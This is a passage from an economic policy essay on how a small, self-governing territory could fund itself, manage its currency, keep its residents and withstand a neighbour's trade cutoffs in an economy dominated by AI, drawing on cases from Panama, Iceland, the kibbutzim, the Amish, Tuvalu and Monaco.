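Capital usually leaves a country when firms build their next factory elsewhere instead of replacing the old one, so how fast it leaves depends on how fast firms make new investments. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing capital in place but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital returns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. If capital returns 100 percent, this takes a year at most. An investor who started with $100 million in each country would have $10 million to redirect in the first year at the lower return, and $200 million at the higher one.

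This happens faster because AI chips lose value quickly. A data centre whose owner stops buying new chips could lose about half its value in two years.

Factories today also need skilled workers, who tie them to particular places. Trammell and Patel expect robot factories to be able to go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space. Governments could agree not to undercut one another's tax rates, but this may get harder too. Tax havens now have small economies, so larger countries can punish them without doing much harm to themselves. A haven that attracted most of the world's new capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

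### Taxing wages and spending

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the future of taxation into two stages. In stage 1, human work loses most of its economic value, but humans still do most of the consuming. The most that a government can then raise from taxes on labour, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 percent of output when labour earns 60 percent of income, and less than 10 percent when labour earns 10 percent.

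The territory is unusual because humans would still do most of the work inside its border. A tax on its bakers and roofers can pay its teachers, whatever happens to wages outside, but it cannot pay for imports such as turbines.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying on consumption taxes in stage 1. A constant tax on spending at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on both wages and the wealth people already have. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100,000 of savings buys only $80,000 of goods. Because the rate is constant, the tax gives people no reason to spend sooner. In the extreme case where nobody earns wages, a government in the model could make consumption almost equal by setting a very high rate and sharing out the revenue.

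Evasion and unpaid work at home prevent this in practice. A sales tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing by hand untaxed. The rates would also have to be high. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its current taxes. The shift to home production might be less of a problem for the territory than for other places, since people who grow vegetables to avoid a tax also keep up a skill it might need if trade stopped.

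The case for consumption taxes mostly holds when a small jurisdiction acts alone, because people move less readily than capital. Residents who spend their money at home pay the tax no matter where they have invested their savings. But someone who emigrates before spending a fortune escapes it, so the risk that the richest residents will leave limits how high the rate can go.

A consumption tax can also apply to AI services. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text or other data by which AI companies often bill customers. The revenue would go to the place where people use the model, so a company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre. Cloud firms would check the number of tokens. If they could not, they would apply a standard charge or, as a last resort, inspect how the model works.

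Suppose residents of the example territory spend $1 billion a year on AI services for personal use, half of what the territory spends on digital and medical services. A 10 percent token tax would raise $100 million. But the territory is too small to affect the world price of AI, so its residents would pay nearly all of the tax. The government would also depend on outside firms to count the tokens, and anyone who ran a model at home could avoid the tax.

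### Taxing machines and land

Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing the normal return on capital, meaning the return investors need before they will invest at all. But if a government cannot raise its consumption tax high enough, they consider some tax on capital worthwhile, because the gain in equality outweighs the slower growth.

This exception does not hold for a small jurisdiction acting alone, because the model has only one government and capital therefore has nowhere else to go. Suppose tenants' buildings in the example territory are worth $10 billion, and the territory taxes them at 2 percent a year. The tax raises $200 million a year but, like a risk of seizure, it lowers what tenants will offer for the land. Once the leases come up for renewal, annual lease income falls by $200 million, which cancels the tax revenue. The territory may even lose money, because the tax also encourages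 tenants to build smaller buildings.

Taxes on land avoid this problem because land can't be moved. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and mineral deposits. They warn that the supply of some things only looks fixed. A heavy tax on mineral deposits, for example, would discourage people from searching for new ones.

A land tax can't take more than the land earns. If a hectare rents for $10,000 and the tax is $11,000, nobody will want to own it. Trammell and Patel therefore doubt that resource taxes could do much to limit inequality worldwide while resources earn such a small share of income. The territory needs far less revenue, since it only has to cover its own spending. But its collective leases already bring in the rent on land used by outsiders, so a land tax would raise extra money only from land that residents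 own privately.

### Harvesting from autonomous AI

In Korinek and Lockwood's stage 2, AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption can't reach that share. They therefore model a single AI that owns all the capital. Each year the AI spends part of its resources on its own goals, the government takes a fraction of the rest for humans, and what remains becomes next year's capital. The government has to decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow.

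In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4 percent a year. A society that cares more about the future should tax less. If people are less willing to put off consumption in return for growth, the best rate also depends on how fast the capital grows. If the capital grows 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

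Suppose $100 billion of capital grows to $120 billion by the end of the first year. A 4 percent tax takes $4.8 billion and leaves the capital 15.2 percent larger than at the start. An 11 percent tax takes $13.2 billion and leaves it 6.8 percent larger. After about 14 years, the lower tax brings in more money each year.

The territory could not collect such a tax alone. The AI in the model can't move or refuse to pay, but an AI system near the territory could keep its capital across the border. The reasoning about patience still applies to capital that the territory owns, so the territory can draw on its fund in this way even if it can't tax AI systems.

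### Choosing a currency

A country can't have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent interest rate all at once. Economists call this rule the impossible trinity, and it leaves the territory four main options.

| Arrangement | Fixed exchange rate | Free movement of capital | Own interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own currency, floating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Own currency, pegged, no controls | Yes | Yes | No |
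| Own currency, pegged, with controls | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neighbour's currency | Yes | Yes | No |

To see why the rule holds, suppose the territory issues a currency called the crown and promises to exchange each one for an outside dollar. It sets its interest rate at 4 percent to help home builders, while savings outside earn 8 percent. Anyone can borrow a million crowns, swap them for a million dollars and make $40,000 in a year. The territory's central bank has to supply those dollars and soon runs out. It can avoid this only by raising its interest rate to 8 percent, restricting the swaps or letting the crown fall.

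A floating crown helps when exports collapse. If it falls from $1 to 80 cents, a bowl priced at 200 crowns costs an outside buyer $160 instead of $200, without anyone negotiating a wage cut. But an imported insulin pump that costs $1,000 rises from 1,000 crowns to 1,250. The fund partly protects the government's budget, because its annual payout of $3 billion is now worth 3.75 billion crowns, but residents with debts in dollars have no such protection.

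A peg keeps import prices steadier but requires reserves. In the strictest version, called a currency board, the territory holds a dollar's worth of outside assets for every crown it issues. If residents hold $2 billion worth of crowns in cash and the assets backing them earn 5 percent, the territory makes $100 million a year. A territory that uses its neighbour's currency gives up this profit, which economists call seigniorage.

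The best-known argument for using a neighbour's currency comes from Panama, which made the US dollar legal tender in 1904 and has no central bank. Moreno-Villalaz (1999), in *Lessons from the Monetary Experience of Panama*, reported that inflation averaged 3 percent a year from 1961 to 1997. Interest rates on commercial loans were less than 2 percentage points above the main US lending rate, while borrowers elsewhere in Latin America typically paid the equivalent of 20 percent or more in dollars. He also argued that Panama saved about as much by holding smaller reserves as it lost in seigniorage.

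Foreign banks served some of the functions of a central bank in Panama. When riots in the Canal Zone led Panama to break off relations with the United States in early 1964, local deposits fell by 12 percent in three months. But the banks brought in money from their head offices, and their lending in Panama rose by 6.6 percent. Moreno-Villalaz, an adviser to Panama's finance ministry, considered the system optimal, but it depended on access to American money.

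### Panama in 1988

In February 1988, American grand juries indicted Panama's military ruler, Manuel Noriega, on drug charges. The United States then froze the Panamanian government's accounts in American banks and withheld payments to it, including those from the Panama Canal. Panama's dollar notes normally arrived by plane from the Federal Reserve Bank in Miami, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Panama faces banking crisis*. Customers were already withdrawing their savings, and on 3 March the authorities closed the banks.

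Employers could not meet their payrolls, and workers could not cash their paychecks, as the Los Angeles Times' *Regime's Economy Seen as 'Mortally Wounded'* reported. People bartered or used whatever cash they had. Imports fell by more than half in March, according to the CIA.

The banks reopened on 9 May with limits on withdrawals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), customers could withdraw up to a quarter of the money in their checking accounts and no more than $50 from savings, though Moreno-Villalaz gives the checking limit as half. Fixed-term deposits stayed frozen, but banks could issue tradable certificates that people could use to pay off bank loans. The certificates sold at a discount of 15 to 25 percent, so a saver could sell a $10,000 certificate for about $8,000 to someone who owed a bank $10,000.

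Output fell that year by 15.6 percent according to Moreno-Villalaz, and by 20 percent according to GAO (1989), which also reports that unemployment doubled to 23 percent. The government lost about half its revenue. It cut spending by more than half but still had a $200 million deficit. It also stopped paying its foreign debts, which saved about $400 million a year.

Even so, Noriega did not give in, and Panamanians suffered heavily as a result. In September, the US National Intelligence Council's *Economic Actions Against Panama* (1988) judged that the measures were probably hurting American firms and Noriega's opponents more than his government. He stayed in power until the United States invaded in December 1989.

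Moreno-Villalaz blames the crisis on the political conflict, not on the use of the dollar. He is right that frozen accounts would have hurt Panama whatever currency it used. But if Panama had issued its own currency, employers could have kept paying wages and people could have kept buying local food. The government would still have needed dollars for imports.

The territory could be even more exposed, because its neighbour's money might exist only as entries on computers outside the territory. A cut-off could then stop every local payment within seconds. The territory could prepare by running a payment system on its own computers and keeping an emergency currency ready. Panama's certificates kept most of their value because people could pay debts with them. An emergency currency would be useful for the same reason if the government accepted it for taxes.

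### Iceland's capital controls

Having its own currency, the króna, did not spare Iceland a crisis. Its three largest banks failed within ten days in autumn 2008 and defaulted on $85 billion. According to Kjarninn's *Iceland back on track eight years after bank collapse* (2017), the króna lost almost half its value, which was disastrous for households and firms with debts in foreign currencies. On 28 November the government imposed capital controls, after which people could get foreign currency only through the central bank.

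Foreigners held krónur worth about 40 percent of GDP and might have tried to sell them all at once. The IMF, which lent Iceland $2.1 billion, credits the capital controls with steadying the króna and avoiding higher interest rates. But the controls also created a second market abroad, where krónur usually sold for less than half the official price, according to *IMF Advice on Crisis-Driven Capital Controls in Europe* (Honohan, 2020).

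This gap gave people a reason to get around the controls. If a dollar bought 120 krónur at home and 240 abroad, an Icelandic exporter who had earned $1 million could get twice as many krónur by exchanging it abroad. The central bank would not receive the dollars. Other residents claimed their foreign travel allowance several times, or bought expensive items abroad and reversed the purchases to leave the money there. Iceland closed many of these loopholes in 2009 and 2010.

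The government had planned to remove the controls within two years, but they lasted more than eight. They hindered Icelandic companies that did business abroad and deterred foreign investors, according to The Global Treasurer's *Iceland lifts capital controls* (2017). The cost of this is hard to estimate. The Iceland Chamber of Commerce (2014) estimated losses of 260 billion krónur a year from the unresolved dispute over the failed banks' assets, but the controls were only part of that dispute. Baldursson and Portes argued in *Capital controls and the resolution of failed cross-border banks* that lifting the controls would probably gain Iceland much less than another currency crisis would cost. Other economists thought the controls had been unnecessary from the start.

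The controls also gave Iceland something to bargain with. In 2015, the failed banks' creditors agreed to give up assets worth 17 percent of GDP so they could take the rest of their money out. In *Capital controls as a bargaining device*, Baldursson, Portes and Thorlaksson (2023) modelled the negotiations and concluded that Iceland had bargained well. Iceland lifted most of the controls in March 2017, though some foreign investors who had refused its terms had to wait until 2019.

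Iceland had trapped a large amount of foreigners' money, but the example territory would have $100 billion of its own money outside. If it trapped its tenants' $10 billion of buildings, the outside authorities could freeze ten times as much in return.

### When residents move their savings

Residents take money out too. The head of an Icelandic insurance company told Insurance Journal (2014) that she was more worried about Icelanders moving their money abroad than about foreigners doing so.

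Suppose residents of the example territory keep $20 billion in local banks, which have lent most of it for houses and farms. The savings earn 5 percent but could earn 8 percent outside, so residents decide to move a quarter of them. The banks now need $5 billion in outside money, nearly as much as the territory spends on imports in a year, and they can't demand that homeowners repay their mortgages early. A floating crown would fall sharply, while defending a pegged one would drain the central bank's reserves. If the territory used its neighbour's currency, its banks might have to close.

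But the residents still own the $5 billion, which now earns them $400 million a year instead of $250 million. If they stay in the territory and spend that income there, they still pay consumption tax on it. A gradual outflow may therefore improve the territory's external accounts. Outflows are most dangerous when they happen quickly or when the savers eventually leave too.

An exit tax, charged on money that leaves, slows the outflow only if the gap in returns is small. If r is the annual return outside, h is the return at home and x is the tax rate, moving money for n years pays when

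(1 − x)(1 + r)ⁿ > (1 + h)ⁿ

If money leaving the territory is taxed once at 10 percent, and returns are 8 percent outside and 5 percent at home, savers who move their money out come out ahead after just under four years. If outside returns rise to 20 percent, this takes less than ten months. Announcing the tax in advance gives everyone a reason to move their money out before it starts. Iceland could collect so much from the banks' creditors because it had already stopped their money from leaving.

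Limits on withdrawals delay people from moving their money but rarely stop them. Cyprus, which uses the euro, limited cash withdrawals to €300 a day in March 2013 after its two largest banks failed. Honohan reports that deposits still fell by almost 20 percent in a year, partly because the government allowed many exemptions. Large depositors who had withdrawn their money in 2012 got all of it back, while those who stayed at the biggest bank lost 47.5 percent of their uninsured deposits. Savers who remember this will probably withdraw sooner next time. Honohan thinks the European Central Bank could have lent enough to make the limits unnecessary, but chose not to.

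Strict capital controls can work for a while. Ukraine's controls helped stop its currency from collapsing in 2015, but the government also tightened monetary policy and carried out other reforms. Its earlier controls had been easy to evade, so they mostly burdened firms that obeyed the law.

Importers can also get around controls by overpaying for goods. An importer can pay $1.2 million for machinery worth $1 million and ask the supplier to put the extra $200,000 in an account outside the territory. If importers in the example territory overpaid by 5 percent on all imports, about $300 million a year would leave. Officials could compare invoices with market prices, but this is difficult for custom-made machines and software.

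A reserve lets banks stay open while savers withdraw their money. To survive an outflow as large as Cyprus's, the example territory would need about $4 billion. It could keep this in safe assets, or let the fund sell $4 billion of its shares in an emergency and lend the money to local banks, with their mortgages as security. If the mortgages paid 5 percent and the shares would have earned 8 percent, the loan would cost the fund $120 million a year until the banks repaid it.

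Such a loan is possible only if the outside custodian releases the money. Otherwise, the banks would have to rely on any gold the territory kept at home. If that ran out, the territory would have to ration outside money, giving priority to essential imports like insulin, while residents used the emergency currency to pay one another.

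## Keeping residents when life outside is richer

Residents who move only their savings out of the territory still live, work and pay consumption tax there. If they leave too, the territory also loses their labor and the tax they paid. The damage depends on who leaves, since a town can lose 50 residents at random without much trouble but may not be able to replace its only two doctors.

### Who leaves first

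The economist George Borjas theorized that emigrants' skills depend on how unequal incomes are in the place they leave and the place they move to. When everyone at home earns about the same, the most productive people gain most by moving somewhere that pays more for skill. When incomes are more unequal at home than outside, the least productive people gain most by leaving.

The territory could easily face the second case. Say a surgeon there earns $80,000 and a cleaner $30,000, while the digital economy hires neither but pays every human who settles in it $50,000 a year. The cleaner would gain $20,000 by leaving, and the surgeon would lose $30,000. If the territory split their combined income equally, each would get $55,000 and neither would gain by leaving. But if the stipend were $100,000, at least one of them would gain by leaving, however the territory divided their income.

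If the digital economy paid no stipend, only people with their own money could afford to leave, so the richest would probably go first. Outside medicine would also attract the sick, and the young would have the most years to enjoy a richer life.

### What happened in the kibbutzim

Israel's kibbutzim provide the best evidence on how equality affects whether people leave. For most of the twentieth century, these communities pooled their members' earnings and divided them equally. Members could leave and earn an ordinary wage in the city, but those who left lost their share of the land, houses and factories. In 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members.

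Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, treats this arrangement as insurance. People join before they know how productive they will be, and those who turn out to be productive are then tempted to leave. If half the members could earn θH outside and the other half θL, equal sharing keeps everyone only if

K ≥ (θH − θL) / 2

where K is what the common property provides per member. With outside wages of $60,000 and $20,000, the property has to provide $20,000 each. If it provides only $10,000, equal sharing gives everyone $50,000 and the high earners leave. The kibbutz could keep them by paying them $60,000, which would leave $40,000 for each of the others. The others would also get $40,000 if the high earners left, because leavers give up their share of the property.

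Abramitzky studied who left kibbutzim using a 4 percent sample of Israel's population that linked people's answers in the 1983 and 1995 censuses. More than a fifth of kibbutz members left between the two censuses. Having at least a high school education raised the chance of leaving by 9.8 percentage points, and a highly skilled occupation raised it by over 8. Low-skilled members were over 9 points less likely to leave. Abramitzky (2009), in *The effect of redistribution on migration*, found that leavers were also more skilled than other migrants from the countryside, which suggests that equal sharing, and not just the attraction of cities, drove them out. People who joined a kibbutz had earned less beforehand than people who did not join, even though kibbutzim screened applicants.

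A financial crisis showed that shared property helped keep members from leaving. In 1985 the Israeli government's programme against inflation made many kibbutzim's debts far more expensive, and regulators then stopped kibbutzim from covering one another's debts. Some suddenly became much poorer than others, mostly because of bad luck in when they had borrowed. While all kibbutzim still shared equally among their members, each extra point on a four-point credit rating went with an exit rate 0.57 percentage points lower, after adjusting for factors such as group size and age. The share of members voting for socialist parties made no difference to exit rates.

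The theory implies that shared wealth keeps productive people in particular, but Abramitzky could not test this directly. The census sample did not include the name of each person's kibbutz, so he could not compare the skills of people who left rich kibbutzim with those of people who left poor ones.

Poorer kibbutzim were also more likely to give up equal pay. From 1998, many cut the effective tax on members' earnings from 100 percent to between 20 and 50 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalist Kibbutz or from Marx to Rawls* (2011). Abramitzky expected this to slow departures, but in 2007 his only evidence was anecdotes and official reports. In *How Responsive is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistribution Policies*, Abramitzky and Victor Lavy found that students invested more in education where kibbutzim had reformed earlier. More schooling may not help a kibbutz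 keep them, since educated members had been the most likely to leave.

The reformed kibbutzim kept a safety net and typically still owned their land in common, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Capitalist Kibbutz* (2022).

The example territory's fund and leases bring in $4,000 per resident a year. By Abramitzky's rule, full equality would then be safe only if the two groups' outside wages differed by no more than $8,000. A gap that small would have been unusual in Israel, but it might be normal in a digital economy that paid humans almost nothing for their work, so the territory could perhaps sustain more equality than a kibbutz could.

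### How the Amish keep their children

A community can also keep most of its people without equality. The Amish have no common fund like a kibbutz's, but the sociologist Donald Kraybill and his colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of Amish children stay. There are now about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years because they have large families. If couples in a territory had only two children and 15 percent of each generation left, it would lose nearly half its people in four generations.

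Amish families outgrew their land and then could not afford more. In many of the largest settlements, most men no longer farm. They build furniture, sheds and houses, run shops and market stalls, or, in northern Indiana, work in factories that make recreational vehicles. Young people without a farm could stay because outsiders would buy what they made or hire them. The territory's young people would have no nearby factory to hire them, so they would need affordable land, work for other residents, or work producing one of the few exports that machines had not replaced.

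Each Amish congregation of a few dozen families agrees on its own rules for technology. Members consider what a device would do to family and community life, and they often restrict where people keep it or who owns it without forbidding its use. Many congregations forbid members to own cars but let them hire a driver. They may also ban telephones from the house but allow one in a shed that several families share.

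In Holmes County, Ohio, the sociologist Charles Hurst and the anthropologist David McConnell found that stricter Amish groups kept more of their children than more permissive ones. That doesn't prove that stricter rules make people stay, because strict groups also have less contact with outsiders. But the variety of groups may help keep people Amish, since someone who finds one congregation's rules unbearable can join a more relaxed one nearby. The territory could copy this by letting its districts set different rules.

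### Tuvalu and the Compact states

The Amish can turn down a richer life partly because they grow up expecting to. Pacific islanders are a better guide to what happens when people who don't object to modern life get the chance to move.

Under the Falepili Union, a 2023 treaty, Australia offers Tuvaluans 280 permanent visas a year by random ballot. The financial incentive to move is large. Half of Tuvaluans consume less than A$3,887 a year, while Australia's minimum wage was A$24.95 an hour at the time of the first ballot, according to the Devpolicy Blog (2025). A full-time worker on that wage would earn almost 13 times what the median Tuvaluan consumes, although Australian prices are higher.

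That ballot, in June and July 2025, attracted 8,750 registrations from a country with about 10,000 residents. McAdam (2026), in *Mobility provisions in recent Australia–Pacific bilateral agreements*, warns against treating these registrations as decisions to leave. Registering cost A$25, and winners can hold a permanent visa without using it. The total also included family members. Partway through the ballot, AAP reported that 1,124 main registrations covered 4,052 applicants. A Devpolicy Blog reader added that many husbands and wives had entered separately, each listing the same children, and that some entrants already lived in New Zealand.

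Far fewer people have left. More than 100 had moved by mid-April 2026, according to the Australian High Commission's *The Falepili Mobility Pathway visa ballot reopens for Tuvaluans* (2026). A second ballot, for another 280 places, ran from 1 May to 1 June.

Departures could still grow. Tuvalu also gets 100 places a year under Australia's regular Pacific visa, which brings Australia's total to 380, according to the Devpolicy Blog (2026). New Zealand offers another 75. *Tuvalu's national labour migration policy ten years on* (Bedford, 2026) gives an estimated population of 9,420 for 2026. If Tuvaluans used all 455 places in one year and nobody returned, almost 5 percent of the current population would leave.

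Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) answers this worry in *Falepili Mobility Pathway* (2026), a set of internal briefing papers. It points out that visa holders can travel back and forth as often as they like, and that the ballot gives people of every skill level an equal chance. When nearly everyone enters a random draw, the winners should be fairly typical, but those who choose to move may not be, and a few people matter a great deal in a small country. The first arrivals included a dentist and a pastor, according to The Independent.

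Each departure also makes the next one easier, because later migrants give up much less than the first did. Ataneka (2026), in *A fairer Pacific migration system starts with Kiribati*, describes how one person moves, then a sibling, then cousins and whole families, until they can form a congregation. In Logan, Australia, he attended a church with a Tuvaluan pastor and Tuvaluan hymns. He also reports that about 6,500 Tuvaluans live in New Zealand, equal to 59 percent of the population of Tuvalu. Most of them were probably born outside Tuvalu, since New Zealand's 2023 census counted only 2,244 people born in Tuvalu.

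The Compact states are a harsher test because the United States doesn't cap migration from them. Citizens of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau can live and work there without a visa. GAO estimated in 2020 that about 94,000 people from these countries lived in the United States and its territories, including their young children born there, up from about 56,000 roughly a decade earlier. The three countries together have about 140,000 residents. The Marshall Islands' census count fell from about 53,000 people in 2011 to 42,000 in 2021.

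According to the Devpolicy Blog, free movement has generally not emptied the countries that have it. The Marshall Islands, for example, are still populated. But if a territory lost a fifth of its people every decade, its population would halve in about 31 years.

Remittances can also disappear. In the early 2000s, more than 350 Tuvaluans worked on foreign ships at any one time, and over half the population relied directly on the money they sent home. Bedford reports that only six had such jobs in 2024, partly because of advances in shipping technology. Tuvaluans have since found work in Australian meat processing and on New Zealand farms, but the territory's emigrants would have no such jobs.

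### Staying at home but buying outside

Residents could use the digital economy without leaving the territory, by buying medicine, schooling, advice or companionship from outside.

A town of 5,000 people might have a clinic with a fixed running cost of $2 million a year, or $400 per resident. An outside service offers better diagnosis by video for $100 a year. Once half the town has switched, the clinic has to charge everyone else $800. More people switch, and the clinic closes. Each resident now saves $300 a year and may get better advice, but nobody in town can set a broken leg or deliver a baby.

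If this happened in 200 such towns, the territory's imports would rise by $100 million a year and its clinics would lose $400 million in income. Doctors and nurses without patients would have less reason to stay. Local schools face the same problem, because a teacher costs the same whether the class has 20 pupils or 10.

The effects of buying companionship are harder to record in the accounts. A resident who spends most evenings talking to a digital friend has less time for human friends, who may then look for digital ones too. Relatives and friends are a large part of why people stay in a poorer place, but someone whose closest friends are digital could move away without losing them.

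A ban would protect the clinic, but a patient with a disease that only the outside service can treat would have to emigrate to get help, and would probably take the family too. The territory would then lose several residents to prevent a $100 import. Enforcing the ban would also require searching homes for hidden receivers.

Rationing could work more like the Amish telephone shed. Residents could reach the outside service only from a terminal in the clinic, after seeing a local doctor. If a quarter of residents used it each year at $100 each, imports would rise by $25 million instead of $100 million, and the doctors would keep their patients. But doctors could favour their friends or refuse treatment to protect their own jobs, so patients would need a quick way to appeal.

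A tax on the service would have to be 300 percent to raise its price to the clinic's $400, and sick people would pay most of it. Taxing every resident $400 to fund the clinic would be simpler. Residents could still buy outside advice for another $100 without causing the clinic to close. This would cost $400 million a year across the territory, which is what the clinics already cost. However, doctors whose patients go elsewhere for everything difficult would gradually lose their skills.

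Local hosting means running the AI systems on computers inside the territory. The government could then control what the systems do, for example by barring a digital tutor from encouraging pupils to emigrate. Outside suppliers would also have less power to withdraw the service. If the computers cost $200 million and lost 30 percent of their value a year, keeping them up to date would cost about $60 million a year, plus electricity and any licence fees. Local hosting would not help local doctors, because patients could switch to an AI system just as easily whether it ran nearby or far away.

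The government could solve most of the problem for medicine by funding clinics through taxes and putting the terminals inside them. That wouldn't do much about companionship, which people want at home in the evening. The government could do little about that without spying on residents, so it would have to rely on customs that people accept voluntarily, as the Amish do.

### What departures do to the accounts

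Suppose 30 percent of the example territory's residents leave. Imports fall by the same proportion, from $6 billion to $4.2 billion. Exports fall by half, from $2 billion to $1 billion, because the people who left produced more than their share of exports. Tenants still pay $1 billion for their leases.

| $ billion a year | Before | Leavers take nothing | Leavers take 30% of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
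| Imports | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Exports | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Land leases | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needed from the fund | 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Fund can pay | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Surplus or shortfall | 0 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

If the 300,000 leavers take nothing from the fund, the territory goes from breaking even to an $800 million surplus. If each takes a full $100,000 share, the fund shrinks to $70 billion and the territory runs a $100 million deficit. It would break even if each took just under $89,000.

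The shortfall depends on who leaves. If exports had fallen by only 30 percent, to $1.4 billion, the territory would have needed $1.8 billion from the fund and could have let everyone take a full share. The remaining residents would even have gained, because they would have shared the same lease income among fewer people.

The territory can therefore run a surplus while its community is dying. If half of the original million residents worked and 240,000 of those who left were workers, the territory would go from one worker for every two residents to one for every 2.7. The remaining workers would still have to look after the old, teach the children and staff the courts. With only 10,000 people left, imports would cost $60 million a year and leases would bring in $1 billion, if the tenants stayed. Despite that surplus, the territory could hardly run a hospital, let alone govern a million hectares.

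A designer should therefore track how many working-age residents the territory has and how many people work in essential jobs such as nursing, as well as its finances. Counting how many leavers come back would also help.

### Charging people for leaving

Judging by the table, the territory could keep more residents by letting leavers take nothing, but some people might then have a legal right to leave and no means of supporting themselves outside. The kibbutzim had this rule for decades, and it probably helped them keep members. Founding members had agreed to it as adults, but their children were born into it. A kibbutz member who left could at least earn a wage in the city, whereas someone who left the territory without a share of the fund might have no income at all.

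The Amish shun people who leave after adult baptism, but not those who leave before it, so young people can choose without losing their families. But Amish children usually finish school at about 14, which makes an outside career harder. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the parents' right to take them out of school at that age in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Justice Douglas partly dissented because the court had not asked most of the children what they wanted.

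Penalties also let a government keep residents without governing well. If leaving costs $100,000, a low departure rate isn't evidence that residents are content. And if those who leave forfeit their shares to those who stay, a majority can enrich itself by making an unpopular minority miserable enough to go.

Paying every leaver a fixed sum has the opposite danger. Suppose the law guarantees $100,000, the fund falls from $100 billion to $80 billion, and 300,000 people leave at once. They take $30 billion, leaving about $71,000 for each person who stays. Everyone then has a reason to leave before the next fall, like savers rushing to withdraw from a weak bank. If the law instead promised each leaver an equal share of the fund's current value, leavers and stayers would each have $80,000.

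The territory could pay leavers an income instead of capital, which would stay in the fund. In the example, spending the whole $800 million surplus would give each of the 300,000 about $2,670 a year. The payments would stop when people came home. They should rise and fall with the fund's payout, so that leavers also receive less in bad years.

Residents who leave should also keep their citizenship and the right to return. Tuvalu's prime minister, Feleti Teo, says the Australian pathway is "not just about one way traffic", and the visa allows unlimited travel, so its holders can go back. A young resident who can try life outside for two years without giving up a home has less reason to stay away for good. The territory would have to keep some housing free for people who came back, and a returning nurse might need retraining.

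## Limiting what the neighbour can cut off

The neighbour controls whether people who leave the territory can return, and whether the fuel, medicine and software that residents buy from outside can enter. If it dislikes one of the territory's laws, it can threaten to stop any of these until the assembly repeals the law. A designer therefore has to know how much damage each stoppage would do, and how long it would last.

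### How trade becomes power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways trade can strengthen a country. It can supply the country with goods such as oil and steel, which he called the supply effect, and it can give the country power over its trading partner, which he called the influence effect. Liu and Yang (2025) point out in *International Power* that every sovereign state has some of this power over its partners because it controls its borders and has authority over its own citizens and firms.

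How much power a state gets depends on what each side would lose if trade stopped, and on how quickly each could find another buyer or supplier. A rough measure for either side is

damage = loss per month × months needed to find a substitute

Hirschman's examples included Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany bought 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports, including tobacco, and supplied 52 percent of its imports, including machinery. That trade made up only 1.5 percent of Germany's imports and 1.1 percent of its exports.

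The example territory would be in a much weaker position than Bulgaria. Suppose residents pay $6 billion a year for imports that are worth $12 billion to them, so a complete stoppage costs them $500 million a month. If they need two years to replace the imports, they lose $12 billion, or $12,000 per resident. Outside firms earn a 10 percent profit on these sales, or $50 million a month, and find other customers within a month, so the territory loses 240 times as much as they do. In an outside economy worth $1,000 trillion a year, the firms' $50 million loss is five cents in every million dollars.

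The territory can't do much to increase the neighbour's loss, but it can shorten its own search for substitutes. If it needed one year instead of two to find them, the damage would fall to $6 billion. The risk of a cutoff also depends on who decides, because a hundred competing firms would find it hard to organise a boycott, while one government can order all of them to stop selling.

Liu and Yang find that when relations worsen, countries prepare for later disputes by adjusting their trade to gain more power from threatening to cut it off. Germany often paid Balkan farmers more than the world price, which made it harder for them to sell to anyone else. A territory should therefore be wary of a single buyer or supplier whose terms look too generous.

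### Border checks in Monaco

Monaco lost a dispute with France in 1962 without losing any essential supply. It covered 370 acres and used French electricity, money, railways and telephones. It had levied no direct taxes on residents since 1869, and by early 1962 it had 542 corporations. Its business volume had doubled since 1959 to $200 million a year, according to TIME. French firms complained about the untaxed competition, and the two governments were also quarrelling over control of Radio Monte Carlo.

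France asked Monaco to change its tax system, and Prince Rainier III refused. He said in an interview quoted in *France To End Agreement On Ties With Monaco* that the tax-free privilege was "directly linked with our independence". In April France gave six months' notice that it would end the 1951 agreement governing most of the two countries' relations. From May it also treated Monaco's citizens who lived or worked in France as ordinary foreigners, according to the Gouvernement Princier de Monaco's *A crisis and new Franco-Monegasque agreements*.

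When the notice ran out on 12 October, French customs officers appeared on the border, and traffic jams formed within minutes. Six days later France started charging Monaco international postage, which doubled the price of a letter to 10 American cents (TIME). Residents feared losing their water, gas and light next, but France never had to turn off the electricity. The border posts stayed for a few weeks, until Rainier showed that he was willing to keep negotiating, according to News.mc.

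In May 1963 Monaco agreed to tax the profits of companies that did at least a quarter of their business outside the principality. The rate started at 25 percent and would reach 35 percent in the third year and possibly 40 percent in the fourth. French citizens who had lived in Monaco for less than five years when the old agreement expired became liable for French income tax. In a report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Finances*, Portmann (1963) conceded that Monaco had signed under some pressure.

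Monaco's solvency was never in much danger, because indirect taxes supplied 76 percent of its budget. It also kept its tax exemption for its own citizens and for non-French foreigners. But it could no longer decide for itself how to tax companies, and the rule about French residents still applies more than sixty years later.

About 15,000 of Monaco's 23,500 residents were French, and Portmann's committee in Paris objected to taxing people merely because of their nationality. It asked the French government to reopen the talks, but still recommended approving the agreement because it wanted normal relations with Monaco restored quickly.

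### Free gas in Transnistria

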